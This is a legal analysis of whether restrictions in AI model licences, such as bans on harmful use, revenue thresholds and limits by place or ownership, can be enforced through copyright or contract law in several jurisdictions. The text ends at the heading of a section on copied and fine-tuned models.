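# Can use-restricting AI model licences survive corporate structuring and jurisdiction shopping?

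## What model licences restrict

A model licence grants permission to use the weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model and sets the limits of that permission. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, defines weights as the numerical settings that a model learns during training and that shape its responses. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Some developers publish weights and let people use them however they like. Others attach conditions, such as bans on military work, free use by large companies, or any use by people in certain countries.

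An open-weight model is one whose weights other people can download and run, whatever its licence says. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI put the weights of its Kimi K3 model, about 1.56 terabytes of files, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anyone with the hardware can now run K3 without dealing with Moonshot, as the technology blog Interconnected noted. With hosted access, the weights stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud company, and customers send requests over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their most advanced models private and sell controlled access, Fortune (2026) reported.

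A host can close a customer's account, but a developer cannot take back a file that thousands of people have copied. In a mixed arrangement that Cooley calls managed inference, a company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines for paying customers. That company can cut off a customer who misbehaves, but the developer has a say only if it has an agreement with the company.

Hosted access comes with terms of service, a contract between the provider and the account holder, and such terms have limited use for years. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI ruled out generating content for electoral campaigns and that Microsoft kept a face recognition service for customers it manages directly. Which document applies depends on how a person gets access to the model. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread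 on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked what the rules allowed. The reply was that Google's API terms and its prohibited use policy governed the project, because Dawid_M was calling Google's Gemma model through the API and had not downloaded the weights. The terms for Kimi models also differ between hosted and downloaded versions. Databricks, a data company that offers them as a hosted service, forbids customers to use the models' output to build competing AI systems. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* licence, which covers the downloadable weights, has no such term.

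Ordinary open-source licences are less restrictive than either. The most common, the MIT License and Apache 2.0, permit use, modification and redistribution on light conditions, such as keeping the copyright notice. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not approve licences that discriminate against persons, groups or fields of activity. A licence that bars weapons makers or charges only big companies therefore falls outside the definition, even if anyone can download the weights. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, trace the conflict to the four freedoms of the free software movement, which begin with the freedom to run a program for any purpose. News coverage often calls any downloadable model "open source", so the label does not reliably show what a licence allows.

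### Use, scale, place and ownership

Restrictions in model licences and terms of service fall into four kinds. A restriction by use, or behavioural use clause, forbids stated activities. The licence for M3, a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax, forbids using the model to "assist with, engage in or otherwise support any military purpose". A restriction by scale applies only above a certain size. The licence for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, required companies with more than 700 million monthly active users to obtain a separate licence.

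Restrictions by place or seat depend on where the user is or where the user's company is based. MiniMax's video model H3 excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese overview of recent licence changes. Some of Meta's Llama licences withhold rights from companies whose principal place of business is in the EU. Restrictions by ownership depend on who owns the user's company. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using its hosted Claude models if they are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions it does not serve, such as China.

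Both ownership rules and size rules depend on how companies are connected. A parent is a company that controls another, called its subsidiary, usually by holding most of the subsidiary's shares. The broader term "affiliate" covers companies linked by ownership or control, including two subsidiaries of the same parent. The exact test for affiliation varies between documents, and some give none.

### The rise of the behavioural use clause

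McDuff and colleagues date the first proposals to write ethical limits into AI licences to 2018, and the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) initiative started in 2019 to promote them. Before then, researchers who worried about misuse had to either publish without restrictions or not publish at all, because few had the lawyers to draft anything in between.

The RAIL initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* sets two requirements for a licence to count as a RAIL. It must restrict certain applications, and it must require anyone who redistributes the artefact or builds on it to impose at least the same restrictions. Without this second requirement, a flow-down clause, the restrictions would lapse the first time someone re-uploaded the model. An "Open" RAIL is free of charge and lets recipients relicense the model or its derivatives on any terms that keep the use restrictions. "Open" here refers to price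 and redistribution and does not mean open source.

Developers first applied these licences to prominent models in 2022. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released its multilingual language model BLOOM under a RAIL that forbade, among other things, using it to break the law, spread verifiably false information or predict whether a person would commit a crime. The restrictions covered the weights and their derivatives, with provisions on fine-tuning and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), while the source code stayed under ordinary open-source terms. In August BigScience (2022) adapted the text into a general-purpose licence, the Open RAIL-M, for other developers to use. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out that year under a licence from the same family, and the many models derived from it carried the restrictions far beyond research.

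Model licences have included user thresholds for almost as long as commercial open-weight models have existed. Meta launched its Llama family in February 2023, and its Llama 2 licence later that year combined a list of forbidden uses with the 700-million-user threshold. A licence written partly to prevent harm therefore also kept the weights from Meta's largest rivals. Huxiu recounts that Alibaba, also in 2023, required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to apply before using its first Qwen model.

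### What the clauses say

The closest study of the licences' wording is by McDuff and colleagues (2024). They took 77 clauses from seven licences in current use, including the BigScience licence and those for the language models Llama 2 and Falcon. Two authors independently coded the clauses for the uses they restrict, and the team then mapped the results to existing catalogues of AI harms. The clauses fell into 22 types.

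Almost all the licences restrict discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Most also address privacy, and some have health or military clauses. Narrower clauses cover automating decisions that create or end binding obligations, giving medical advice with an unaccredited system, real-time biometric identification of people in public for law enforcement, and producing malware. One clause requires the licensee to tell end users about known dangers of its system. Nearly all the others are flat prohibitions, though a few have exceptions. The clause on medical advice, for example, allows use under professional oversight.

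A ban on illegal use gives the developer a possible private claim against conduct that the state already forbids. The clauses on medical advice, military work or unlabelled machine-written text cover conduct that may be lawful where the user is, in which case only the licence restricts it. Many clauses also depend on the user's purpose. One common type covers false information spread "to intentionally deceive the public", but the same paragraph of generated text could be satire, a novelist's draft or a fraud. A developer who has only published the weights cannot see the context needed to tell which it is.

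Licences with the same aim can differ in wording. BigScience's licence forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", while Llama's policy covers harassment, abuse, threats and bullying. A harsh but truthful product review might count as disparagement under BigScience's licence but would be unlikely to breach Llama's policy. Some of this variation comes from who drafts the licences. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four licence adopters, one of whom, a researcher and entrepreneur, said licensing was "not our expertise". The authors argue for standard clauses that developers can select from a menu.

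They went on to build a licence generator, which offers ten mandatory clauses and fifteen optional ones. People used it to create 308 licences between March 2024 and May 2025. In the 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues report that the most popular clauses covered deception, illegality and malware, while the least popular covered activities that risk death or bodily harm. They think this is because people find it hard to imagine a text generator causing such harm, not because people consider it less serious. That explanation is plausible, but the pattern still means that developers who write their own restrictions tend to leave out some of the gravest harms.

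### How many models carry them

Adoption of RAILs grew fast at first. Of the Hugging Face repositories that stated a licence, 1% used a RAIL in September 2022 (209 repositories), 10% in January 2023 (4,035) and 24.0% in January 2024 (41,700). Only Apache 2.0 was more common then, at 38.1%, and MIT was third at 17.5%. RAILs ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences, so the most popular models were disproportionately unrestricted. Another 3,566 repositories used the Llama 2 licence, which has behavioural clauses but is not called a RAIL.

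The share had halved by the 2025 count. McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million model repositories and found that almost 650,000 had a licence. They put RAILs at 12.1% of models and open-source licences (MIT, Apache, BSD and GPL) at 61.5%. If those percentages refer to the licensed repositories, as seems likely, some 79,000 carried use restrictions, well above the 2024 figure. McDuff and colleagues describe this as increasing adoption, which is true in absolute numbers, but the number of permissively licensed models grew much faster. The 2025 paper also does not distinguish RAILs from other licences with behavioural clauses, which if anything should have raised the share.

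Both counts treat a repository the same whether it holds a flagship model or a small experiment, so they don't measure how much each model is used. Text-to-image models were the largest group of restricted models in 2024 because of Stable Diffusion. More than a million repositories in the 2025 count had no licence, and some of those may well contain models derived from restricted ones.

### The turn to revenue in 2026

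Since then the most visible new restrictions have been commercial. In July 2025 Moonshot AI had released Kimi K2 under the MIT text plus one sentence, which required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows model releases, called the licence a "janky modified version of the MIT license". For Kimi K3, a year later, Moonshot dropped the MIT name and required a separate agreement from companies that sell access to models and have group revenue above $20 million over twelve months.

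The legal term for that line of business is Model as a Service, which means giving third parties inference (running the model on their inputs) or fine-tuning, usually through an API. Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max covers the same business and a second one, the "AI Work Assistant", meaning coding and office products like those Alibaba sells. Its threshold is $50 million of group revenue. The Qwen Community License 1.0 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an experimental model from 26 August 2026, has no revenue threshold, so even a start-up in either business needs permission before any commercial use. MiniMax relaxed its terms instead. In April it barred all commercial use of its M2.7 model without written authorisation. Two months later, after complaints from users, it let products earning up to $20 million a year use M3 in return for a notice and a "Built with MiniMax M3" label.

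Huxiu attributes the shift to the growth of inference as a business. Cloud companies were earning money by running models that others had paid to train. They had earlier done much the same with database and infrastructure software from MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp, which also rewrote their licences in response. Moonshot has reportedly asked cloud companies for up to 30% of the revenue from Kimi services. The number of firms above the thresholds depends on the market. Interconnected thought $20 million "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it, but Huxiu points out that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, took in only about $7.7 million in 2025.

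Other developers have not added restrictions to their licences and have looked for income elsewhere. DeepSeek released new weights for V4-Pro under the MIT licence in August 2026 and raised the peak price of output from its hosted service by 350% on the same day. Zhipu AI limited its first ChatGLM model to non-commercial research but published GLM-5.3-Flash under MIT. Alibaba restricts its flagship but keeps the smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0.

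Meta now follows the same two-track policy. It released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 in August 2026 (Thurrott, *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version*). *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reported the release of the much larger Muse Spark Open on 15 October. That model has a custom licence. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) lists its terms as a "Built with Muse" label, an acceptable use policy, and a separate licence for companies above a revenue limit, which Lambert puts at $20 million a month across the whole business. The terms also cover derivatives and the model's outputs.

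Google has gone further towards permissive terms. Its earlier *Gemma Terms of Use* incorporated a list of prohibited uses by reference, so everyone who downloaded the weights also accepted the list. On 2 April 2026, Google announced *Gemma 4* under Apache 2.0 and cited, among other advantages, that developers can build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service".

A custom licence in 2026 is weak evidence that the developer has tried to limit misuse, because developers often use such licences to limit competition. The K3 licence and the Qwen Community License require users to obey the law but list no forbidden uses. MiniMax M3 and Muse Spark Open combine revenue limits with use restrictions, but Google and DeepSeek have released major models without the behavioural clauses they attached to earlier ones.

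Lambert expects many companies to ignore Meta's new licence, which no court has tested, and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. Whether he is right depends on whether the restrictions legally bind the person who takes the weights, follow the model when that person copies, fine-tunes or imitates it, and reach the company that actually uses it, which may be a foreign parent behind a small local affiliate. It also depends on whether somebody notices the breach and obtains a remedy from a court with power over the offender. A hosted provider can avoid much of this by cutting off the account, but the publisher of downloadable weights has only the licence to rely on.

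## Whether a use restriction is legally binding at all

A developer who wants to enforce a licence term against someone holding the weights has two main legal tools, copyright and contract. Under copyright law, the developer claims to own the weights, allows copying only on stated terms, and sues for infringement if someone goes outside those terms. Under contract law, the developer argues that the user agreed to the terms and broke them. The developer can enforce a copyright against everyone who has a copy, but a contract only against the people who made it.

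For a copyright claim, the developer must own a right in the weights, and the restriction must be a condition of the permission to copy them. If either is missing, the developer must rely on contract law and show that the user accepted the terms and, in the United States, that federal copyright law does not override them. For either claim, the clause must be definite enough for a court to apply. A company that offers hosted access can stop serving a customer without proving any of this to a judge.

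In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) work through the argument that use restrictions are binding under US law and conclude that most are vulnerable at some step. When they wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued over a responsible-use clause, so precedent has to come from cases about other subjects, such as model trains, video games and song lyrics.

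### Who owns the weights

US copyright protects original expression by a human author, and it is hard to identify a human author for a model's weights, which are a list of billions of numbers. Engineers choose the training data, architecture and training method, but an automated process adjusts the weights, and nobody decides that a particular one should be 0.1 or 1.2. Henderson and Lemley compare this with the US Copyright Office's approach to AI output. The Office refuses to register purely machine-made text and images, and in its 2023 guidance it likened prompts to "instructions to a commissioned artist" because the machine determines how to carry them out. A developer has, if anything, less direct control over individual weights than a user has over a picture generated from a prompt.

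The Supreme Court left that approach in place in March 2026 when it declined to hear Thaler v. Perlmutter, as Mills reported in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (2026). The case doesn't settle the status of weights, because Stephen Thaler wanted to register an image that he said a machine had made on its own, whereas an AI company would name its engineers as authors. The company might cite the Supreme Court's 1884 decision to uphold copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed him and arranged the light, although a machine recorded the image. It could argue that engineers similarly shape the weights by curating data and tuning the training process. The analogy is weak for a large general-purpose model because engineers can't foresee the weights by looking at the training set, whereas a photographer can see roughly what the picture will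 show.

Even if the engineers counted as authors, a copyright claim over the weights would face a second objection. Copyright excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", and weights are in effect the procedure that turns a prompt into an answer. A developer could reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, which is just as functional and unreadable. Someone who downloads a model also copies the whole file, while the defendants in most of the software cases had taken only an interface or some other functional part. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of source code that a programmer wrote by hand, whereas weights are not a translation of any human-written text.

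The developer could instead claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of the training data. The Supreme Court held in a 1991 case about telephone directories that copyright in a compilation requires some creativity in its selection or arrangement. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and filter it automatically, which leaves little room for creativity. A company could also write its own text, train a model to memorise it and claim copyright in the memorised passages. But it would then have to argue in court that models store their training data. AI companies tend to argue that this is rare or impossible in the dozens of lawsuits they are defending.

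The software that loads and runs a model probably does qualify for copyright. This is of little use to the developer, because anyone can run the same weights with different software.

In March 2023 Meta, assuming that it owned the weights of its first Llama model, sent copyright takedown notices to unofficial repositories that hosted them. It gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the notices, and no court ruled on whether it owned the weights. Henderson and Lemley conclude that weights are unprotectable in most cases. That is the better reading of existing US law, but it remains a prediction.

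### Ownership outside the United States

British law is more favourable to developers in one respect, because the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 recognises computer-generated works that have no human author and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. A company that arranged a training run fits that description well. But the work must still be original, and courts now look for an author's free and creative choices, which are hard to find in a work with no human author. The government has consulted on repealing the provision.

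The leading British case on weights was about copyright infringement, not whether use restrictions are binding. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, over the use of its photographs. Getty dropped its claims about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, which also ended its database right claim (Hogan Lovells, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*). On the remaining copyright issue, the High Court held in November 2025 that the model itself was not an infringing copy of the photographs. The judge found that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are the product of patterns learnt in training (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory). Getty obtained permission to appeal on this point in December 2025 (Shepherd and Wedderburn, *Getty Images v Stability AI*) and was due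 to argue it before the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

A week after the Getty judgment, a regional court in Munich took a different view of memorisation. In GEMA v OpenAI, brought by a German music rights society, it held that song lyrics a model had memorised and could repeat were present in the model's parameters, and that this was a reproduction. Both cases concern other people's works inside a model, so neither decides whether the developer owns the weights, but they do bear on the compilation theory. Weights can hardly be a compilation of training data they don't store, and the rights in any part they do store usually belong to others, such as songwriters.

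EU copyright requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation, and Henderson and Lemley cite research by Begoña Gonzalez Otero that reaches a conclusion similar to theirs under EU law. The EU also has a separate database right, dating from 1996, which protects investment and requires no creativity. This right seems a poor fit for model weights, even though training them is expensive. It covers collections of independent items that people can retrieve individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that the right protects money spent on obtaining, checking or presenting data, but not on creating it, and training creates the weights. The right is also open only to makers based in the EU, which excludes most American and Chinese developers.

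Chinese courts have been more willing to protect AI-related work. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised a user's copyright in an image made with Stable Diffusion because of the choices he made in prompting it. That case concerned a model's output rather than the model itself. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court held that a rival had competed unfairly by copying the structure and parameters of the model behind a cartoon video effect on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. A developer can invoke unfair competition law against a business that copies its weights to compete with it, but that law is much less obviously useful against a licensee who obtained the weights lawfully and then used them for a forbidden purpose.

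### Conditions and promises

Even if a court recognised copyright in the weights, a user who broke the licence would not necessarily infringe it. Under US law, breaking a licence term can be infringement only if the term is a condition, which limits the permission itself, rather than a covenant, which is a promise that accompanies the permission.

The Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) is the most helpful precedent for developers. Robert Jacobsen managed a volunteer project that gave away software for controlling model trains under the Artistic License, an open-source licence. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product without the authors' names, copyright notices and description of changes that the licence required. The trial court saw this as at most a breach of contract, rather than copyright infringement. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court that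 mostly hears patent cases, disagreed. The licence allowed people to copy, modify and distribute the files "provided that" they met certain terms, and in California contract law those words usually indicate a condition. The court also rejected the argument that someone who charges nothing has no economic interest to protect, since the notices lead later users back to the project, where they may contribute improvements. But neither side disputed that Jacobsen owned copyright in the code.

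Two years later the Ninth Circuit set a stricter test in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010). Blizzard ran the online game World of Warcraft, whose terms of use banned bots. MDY sold a bot called Glider that played the early levels automatically, and had made $3.5 million in revenue from it by September 2008. Blizzard argued that players who ran Glider infringed its copyright, because their computers copied the game into memory while the players were breaking the terms.

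The court found that the terms did not make permission to play conditional on avoiding bots. Under Delaware law, which governed the agreement, judges read ambiguous terms as promises rather than conditions where possible. More importantly for AI, the court also held that even when a user exceeds the licence, the breach must involve one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, distributing or adapting the work, to count as copyright infringement. It gave the example of a licence to make one copy of a book on the understanding that the licensee won't read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe copyright, but reading the last ten pages would only break a promise, because copyright doesn't cover reading. Without this limit, the court said, a software company could designate "any disfavored conduct during software use as copyright infringement".

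A political operative might download the weights of a model whose licence forbids disinformation, run them on a rented server and post a thousand invented reports of closed polling stations. A careful drafter could make the ban look like a condition by granting permission "provided that" the user avoids disinformation. The exclusive-rights requirement is harder to meet. The operative's wrong is writing and posting the reports, and copyright in the weights gives the developer no control over what people write with them. The developer could argue that the server copied the weights into memory, but Blizzard made the same argument and lost. The developer would be left with a contract claim.

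The result could change if the operative first fine-tunes the model on old propaganda, or uploads the fine-tuned version for others to use, because the copyright owner has exclusive rights to adapt and distribute the work. The Ninth Circuit cited an earlier case in which a hotel had a licence to perform music publicly but not to accompany it with visual representations, and infringed by staging the music with scenes from films. If a model's licence allowed adaptation for any purpose except disinformation, the fine-tuning itself might infringe. Terms about passing on the licence or keeping a notice fit the test even more easily, because they govern distribution directly.

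*Ninth Circuit’s Mixed Opinion in Glider/WoW Bot Case* (2010), a commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, says the rule "drastically narrows" infringement claims and asks how it squares with Jacobsen. The two cases are fairly easy to reconcile, because the notices Katzer's company removed were terms on modifying and distributing the code. The Federal Circuit was also applying Ninth Circuit law as it understood it. Where the two conflict, a federal court in California, where many AI companies are based, would follow the Ninth Circuit.

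In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit made an exception for payment. A licensee who keeps using a work without paying for it arguably infringes, because payment has a distinct connection to all commercial copyright licences. This makes the revenue terms in the Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open licences more likely to be enforceable through copyright than any ban on propaganda. A scale threshold can also determine who receives a licence. A company above the threshold that copies the weights without a separate agreement has no licence to do so, and copying is one of the exclusive rights under copyright.

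### What counts as acceptance

If copyright is unavailable, the developer needs a contract, which requires the user's agreement. US courts readily find agreement when people click to accept. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examines 86 generative AI tools, all of which had terms attached. It notes that courts treat such terms as contracts even though hardly anybody reads them, and cites one large sample in which only 0.2% of internet users opened the linked terms.

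The way a website presents its terms affects whether courts will enforce them. In a 2025 case about the fitness company ClassPass, the Ninth Circuit distinguished three arrangements. A "clickwrap" requires the user to agree to the terms, and courts enforce it. With a "browsewrap", the site's owner posts the terms somewhere on the site and treats anyone who visits as bound by them, which courts do not accept. A "sign-in wrap" puts a notice near the button that users press to continue, and its enforceability falls somewhere between the other two.

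Doubt about whether copyright covers model weights matters far more for copies from unofficial mirrors than for official downloads. Someone who downloads a Llama model from Meta's official repository and clicks to accept the licence has a contract with Meta. Someone who downloads an identical copy that a stranger uploaded without the licence text has agreed to nothing. If copyright covers the weights, he still needs Meta's permission to copy them, and only the licence offers it. It is no defence that he never saw the licence. If copyright does not cover the weights, he needs no permission and owes Meta nothing.

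Meta might argue that he must have known about the terms, since everyone in the field knows that Llama has a licence. That argument could carry more weight against a company whose lawyers had read the licence than against a hobbyist. But in 2024 a federal court in California rejected a related claim by Meta, that the data-collection company Bright Data had breached the terms of Facebook and Instagram by scraping public posts. Bright Data could reach the posts without logging in, so the terms that applied to account holders did not bind it for that purpose.

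Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, and that third-party websites offer Stable Diffusion without displaying any terms. Hosted providers have less trouble because most require an account and ask customers to accept the terms when they open it. OpenAI was an exception in October 2024, when it still offered one version of ChatGPT without a login. The home page linked to the terms, but users could start typing without clicking to accept them.

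### Whether the clause is definite enough

When a contract term is unclear, courts try to work out what the parties meant, and they often read doubtful wording in a standard form against whoever drafted it. A term fails completely only if it has no workable meaning. Vagueness still weakens the developer's position. When MDY's owner created the bot Glider in 2005, Blizzard's terms prohibited "cheats" and "unauthorized third-party software". The Ninth Circuit found it ambiguous whether those words covered bots, so under Arizona law their meaning was a question for a jury.

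Some behavioural clauses clearly cover certain uses but leave many others uncertain. MiniMax's M3 licence forbids using the model to "support any military purpose". An engineer who builds targeting software with M3 breaches it on any reading. Suppose, though, that a catering company uses M3 to plan its menus and deliveries, and one of its forty customers is an army base. Feeding soldiers literally supports a military purpose. A judge who reads unclear wording against the drafter would probably find for the caterer, but the caterer can't be sure in advance.

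Disinformation clauses can miss conduct that their drafters presumably wanted to stop. The BigScience licences, for example, cover verifiably false information spread to harm others. Suppose a public relations firm invents 500 residents who oppose a housing project and posts accurate traffic figures under their names. A court could well find no breach, because the figures are true and the firm would say that it wants to stop a building, not to hurt anyone. OpenAI's usage policy for its hosted models also prohibited "false online engagement", which describes the firm's conduct much better. The BigScience clause is vaguer, but a few more words could have made it cover this case.

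Clauses on professional advice differ in how much they depend on local law. Take an app that reads blood test results and tells users whether to see a doctor, with no clinician involved. Anthropic's policy requires a qualified professional to review such advice before it reaches anyone, so the app breaches it. Llama 2's policy forbids the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession", so a court would have to consult the medical licensing rules where the app operates. Those rules may be detailed and well understood, but the same app could comply with the policy in one country and breach it in another.

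A clear clause can also cover people it should not. The Llama 3.2 policy prohibits intentionally removing the model's safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research, so it covers a researcher who fine-tunes the model to find out how easily its safeguards can be removed.

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell finds a different uncertainty in the flow-down clause of BigScience's Open RAIL-M. Licensees must include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any new agreement, but the licence does not identify who must be able to enforce them. Mitchell imagines that another company improves a BigScience model and that someone uses the improved version to harass him online. He can't tell from the text whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether the company in the middle has to. A second clause obliges licensees to "require"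 their users to comply, which might mean merely including the terms, or sending threats or going to court. Mitchell would have added the words "agree to", which lawyers reliably recognise as the language of contract.

General legal rules fill some of these gaps. Parties can enforce their own contracts, and a copyright owner can sue for infringement. But the contract rule favours whoever dealt with the harasser directly, who may not want to sue, and the copyright rule is no help if nobody owns copyright in the weights. McDuff and colleagues propose a menu of standard clauses to address inconsistent drafting. This would let courts build up settled meanings over time, but it would not determine who may sue. Mitchell thinks a stronger licence could do that by requiring downstream developers to enforce the restrictions and giving victims of misuse the right to enforce them too.

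### Whether copyright law overrides the contract

In the United States, a developer can lose a contract claim over a use restriction even if the clause is clear and the user clicked to accept it. Contract law is state law, and section 301 of the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Most courts apply an extra-element test. They ask whether the claimant must prove something beyond copying, distribution and the other acts that copyright covers, and whether that extra element makes the claim different in kind from an infringement claim.

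A developer does not avoid the problem by giving up its claim to copyright. Courts regularly hold that federal law overrides copyright-like claims to material that copyright leaves free, such as facts and unoriginal databases. Congress left that material for the public to use, and a contract that restored private control would undo its decision. But the Eleventh Circuit once allowed a claim over stolen ideas, reasoning that ideas fall outside copyright altogether. Henderson and Lemley hope other judges will ignore that ruling, but if weights are uncopyrightable, a developer would want courts to follow it.

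The federal appeals courts, known as circuits, are split on when federal copyright law overrides contracts. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence in a software box that barred buyers from using a telephone-directory database commercially. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that contract rights are not equivalent to copyright because a copyright binds everyone, while a contract binds only its parties. On that reasoning, the user's agreement is itself the extra element that distinguishes a contract claim from a copyright claim, and federal law almost never overrides a contract. Many courts follow ProCD.

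The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a narrower view of contracts in a 2022 case between Genius and Google. Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of copying the transcriptions through an intermediary and displaying them in search results, in breach of Genius's terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it could not sue for copyright infringement. The court held that federal law overrode its contract claim because the claim amounted to control over copying and derivative use, which copyright law governs. Henderson and Lemley see a close parallel with AI companies that forbid users to train models on outputs the companies do not own. The parallel is good, but the decision was a summary order, which does not bind later panels of the same court.

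A federal trial judge in California, William Alsup, went further in X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024). X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data for scraping and selling its users' public posts. Alsup applied conflict pre-emption, a separate doctrine under which state law gives way when it obstructs the purposes of a federal statute. He noted that X did not own the posts, and that its users had licensed them to X without giving it any right to exclude others. He reasoned that enforcing X's terms would also have overridden the public's right to fair use and restricted material that copyright leaves free, such as user names and likes. He wrote that X was trying to "entrench its own private copyright system" through standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people. He distinguished these terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties, and said that state privacy laws would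 not be pre-empted. Later that year he let X proceed with an amended claim that the scraping had slowed its servers.

Bans on competition are the restrictions most at risk under these cases. A term that forbids training a rival model on a model's outputs controls copying and derivative use and little else. Courts also have other grounds for refusing to enforce it, since competition law disfavours agreements not to compete and California voids many of them. AI companies would also have to explain why they may train on other people's work without permission while forbidding others to train on theirs.

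Non-commercial terms are more likely to survive a copyright preemption challenge. ProCD upheld one, and even strict circuits tend to let a promise to pay stand, which a ban on unpaid commercial use resembles. The Second Circuit might still strike down a non-commercial term if the use it forbids is copying. Alsup's approach is also less favourable, because he counted X's wish for payment against the company.

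Responsible-use terms have the best prospects of the three because a developer must prove more than copying to show that a user impersonated a real person or wrote malware. Henderson and Lemley compare them to a case in which Abercrombie & Fitch used a photograph of surfers to sell clothes. The surfers' claim survived because the company had not only republished the photograph but also named them in an advertising campaign and sold shirts like the ones they wore. OpenAI could similarly say that it objects to a propaganda campaign and not to the copying of its outputs. A clause against using a model to infringe other people's copyright would fare worse because it is about copying. Henderson and Lemley expect narrow clauses far removed from copying to have the best chance, though they warn that a broad reading of Alsup's opinion could endanger even those.

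The Ninth Circuit is the hardest to classify. Henderson and Lemley list it as "perhaps" among the courts that reject ProCD, and in 2024 it held that copyright law overrode an unjust enrichment claim over how Google displayed websites. Yet in the Blizzard case it relied on ProCD and held that federal law did not override a claim for breach of the ban on bots. A developer suing over malware in California could quote that passage almost word for word.

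Hansen, Xu and Samberg point out in *Contractual Override* that the United States, unlike some other jurisdictions, has no clear statute to stop private contracts from taking away rights that copyright law gives users. American judges have had to decide when contracts may do so. EU statutes void particular contract terms, but in a 2015 case about Ryanair's flight data the Court of Justice held that the database rules' limits on contracts do not apply to a database that the rules don't protect. The owner of such a database may restrict its use by contract, subject to national law. If a court treated model weights the same way, the lack of a property right would leave a European developer freer to impose terms, whereas in New York it would not protect the terms from pre-emption.

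### Claims outside copyright and contract

Other legal claims add little for downloadable weights. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works. Blizzard won on this ground even though it lost on infringement, because MDY had designed Glider to evade the software that kept bots off Blizzard's servers. An AI developer making this claim would first need a copyrighted work behind the control. The Copyright Office also takes the position that bypassing a model's safeguards, including by fine-tuning, is not circumvention of this kind.

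The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, once seemed to cover anyone who broke a website's terms. In 2021 the Supreme Court confined it to people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them. Running a model from complete weights on one's own machine involves no such entry. Trespass claims require damage to the server, at least in California, and running Llama at home doesn't damage Meta's servers. Trade secret law protects only what the owner keeps secret, so it doesn't cover published weights.

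Developers also have reasons not to test their terms in court. A company that trains on scraped web pages benefits when courts refuse to enforce website terms. If it sued over its own terms, a win would strengthen the websites' case against it, and a loss would help establish that terms like its own are unenforceable.

The table covers downloadable weights under US law. The copyright column assumes that a court accepts copyright in the weights, which is doubtful, and the contract column assumes that the user clicked to accept the licence.

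| Restriction | Copyright claim | Contract claim | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful use, such as disinformation or malware | Fails for merely running the model; may reach fine-tuning or distribution for the banned purpose | Good prospects if the clause is narrow and specific | Usually a claim for breach against the person who accepted |
| Pass on the licence, keep notices, use a set name | Strong, as in Jacobsen | Doubtful in the Second Circuit, because the terms govern copying | An infringement claim if copyright exists, otherwise little |
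| Separate licence or fee above a size threshold | Strong, because the company copies without permission or payment | A promise to pay usually survives; a bare ban on large companies is less certain | An infringement claim, or a claim for an agreed fee |
| No commercial use | Plausible where the user copies or distributes for profit | Survives under ProCD; doubtful in the Second Circuit | A claim for breach in most circuits |
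| No use in certain places or by certain owners | Plausible if the licence gives excluded users no permission to copy | Untested | An infringement claim if copyright exists, otherwise uncertain |
| No training of rival models on outputs | None, because the developer does not own the outputs | Weakest of all, on pre-emption and competition grounds | Probably nothing in court |

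## Who is bound once a model is copied, fine-tuned or imitated

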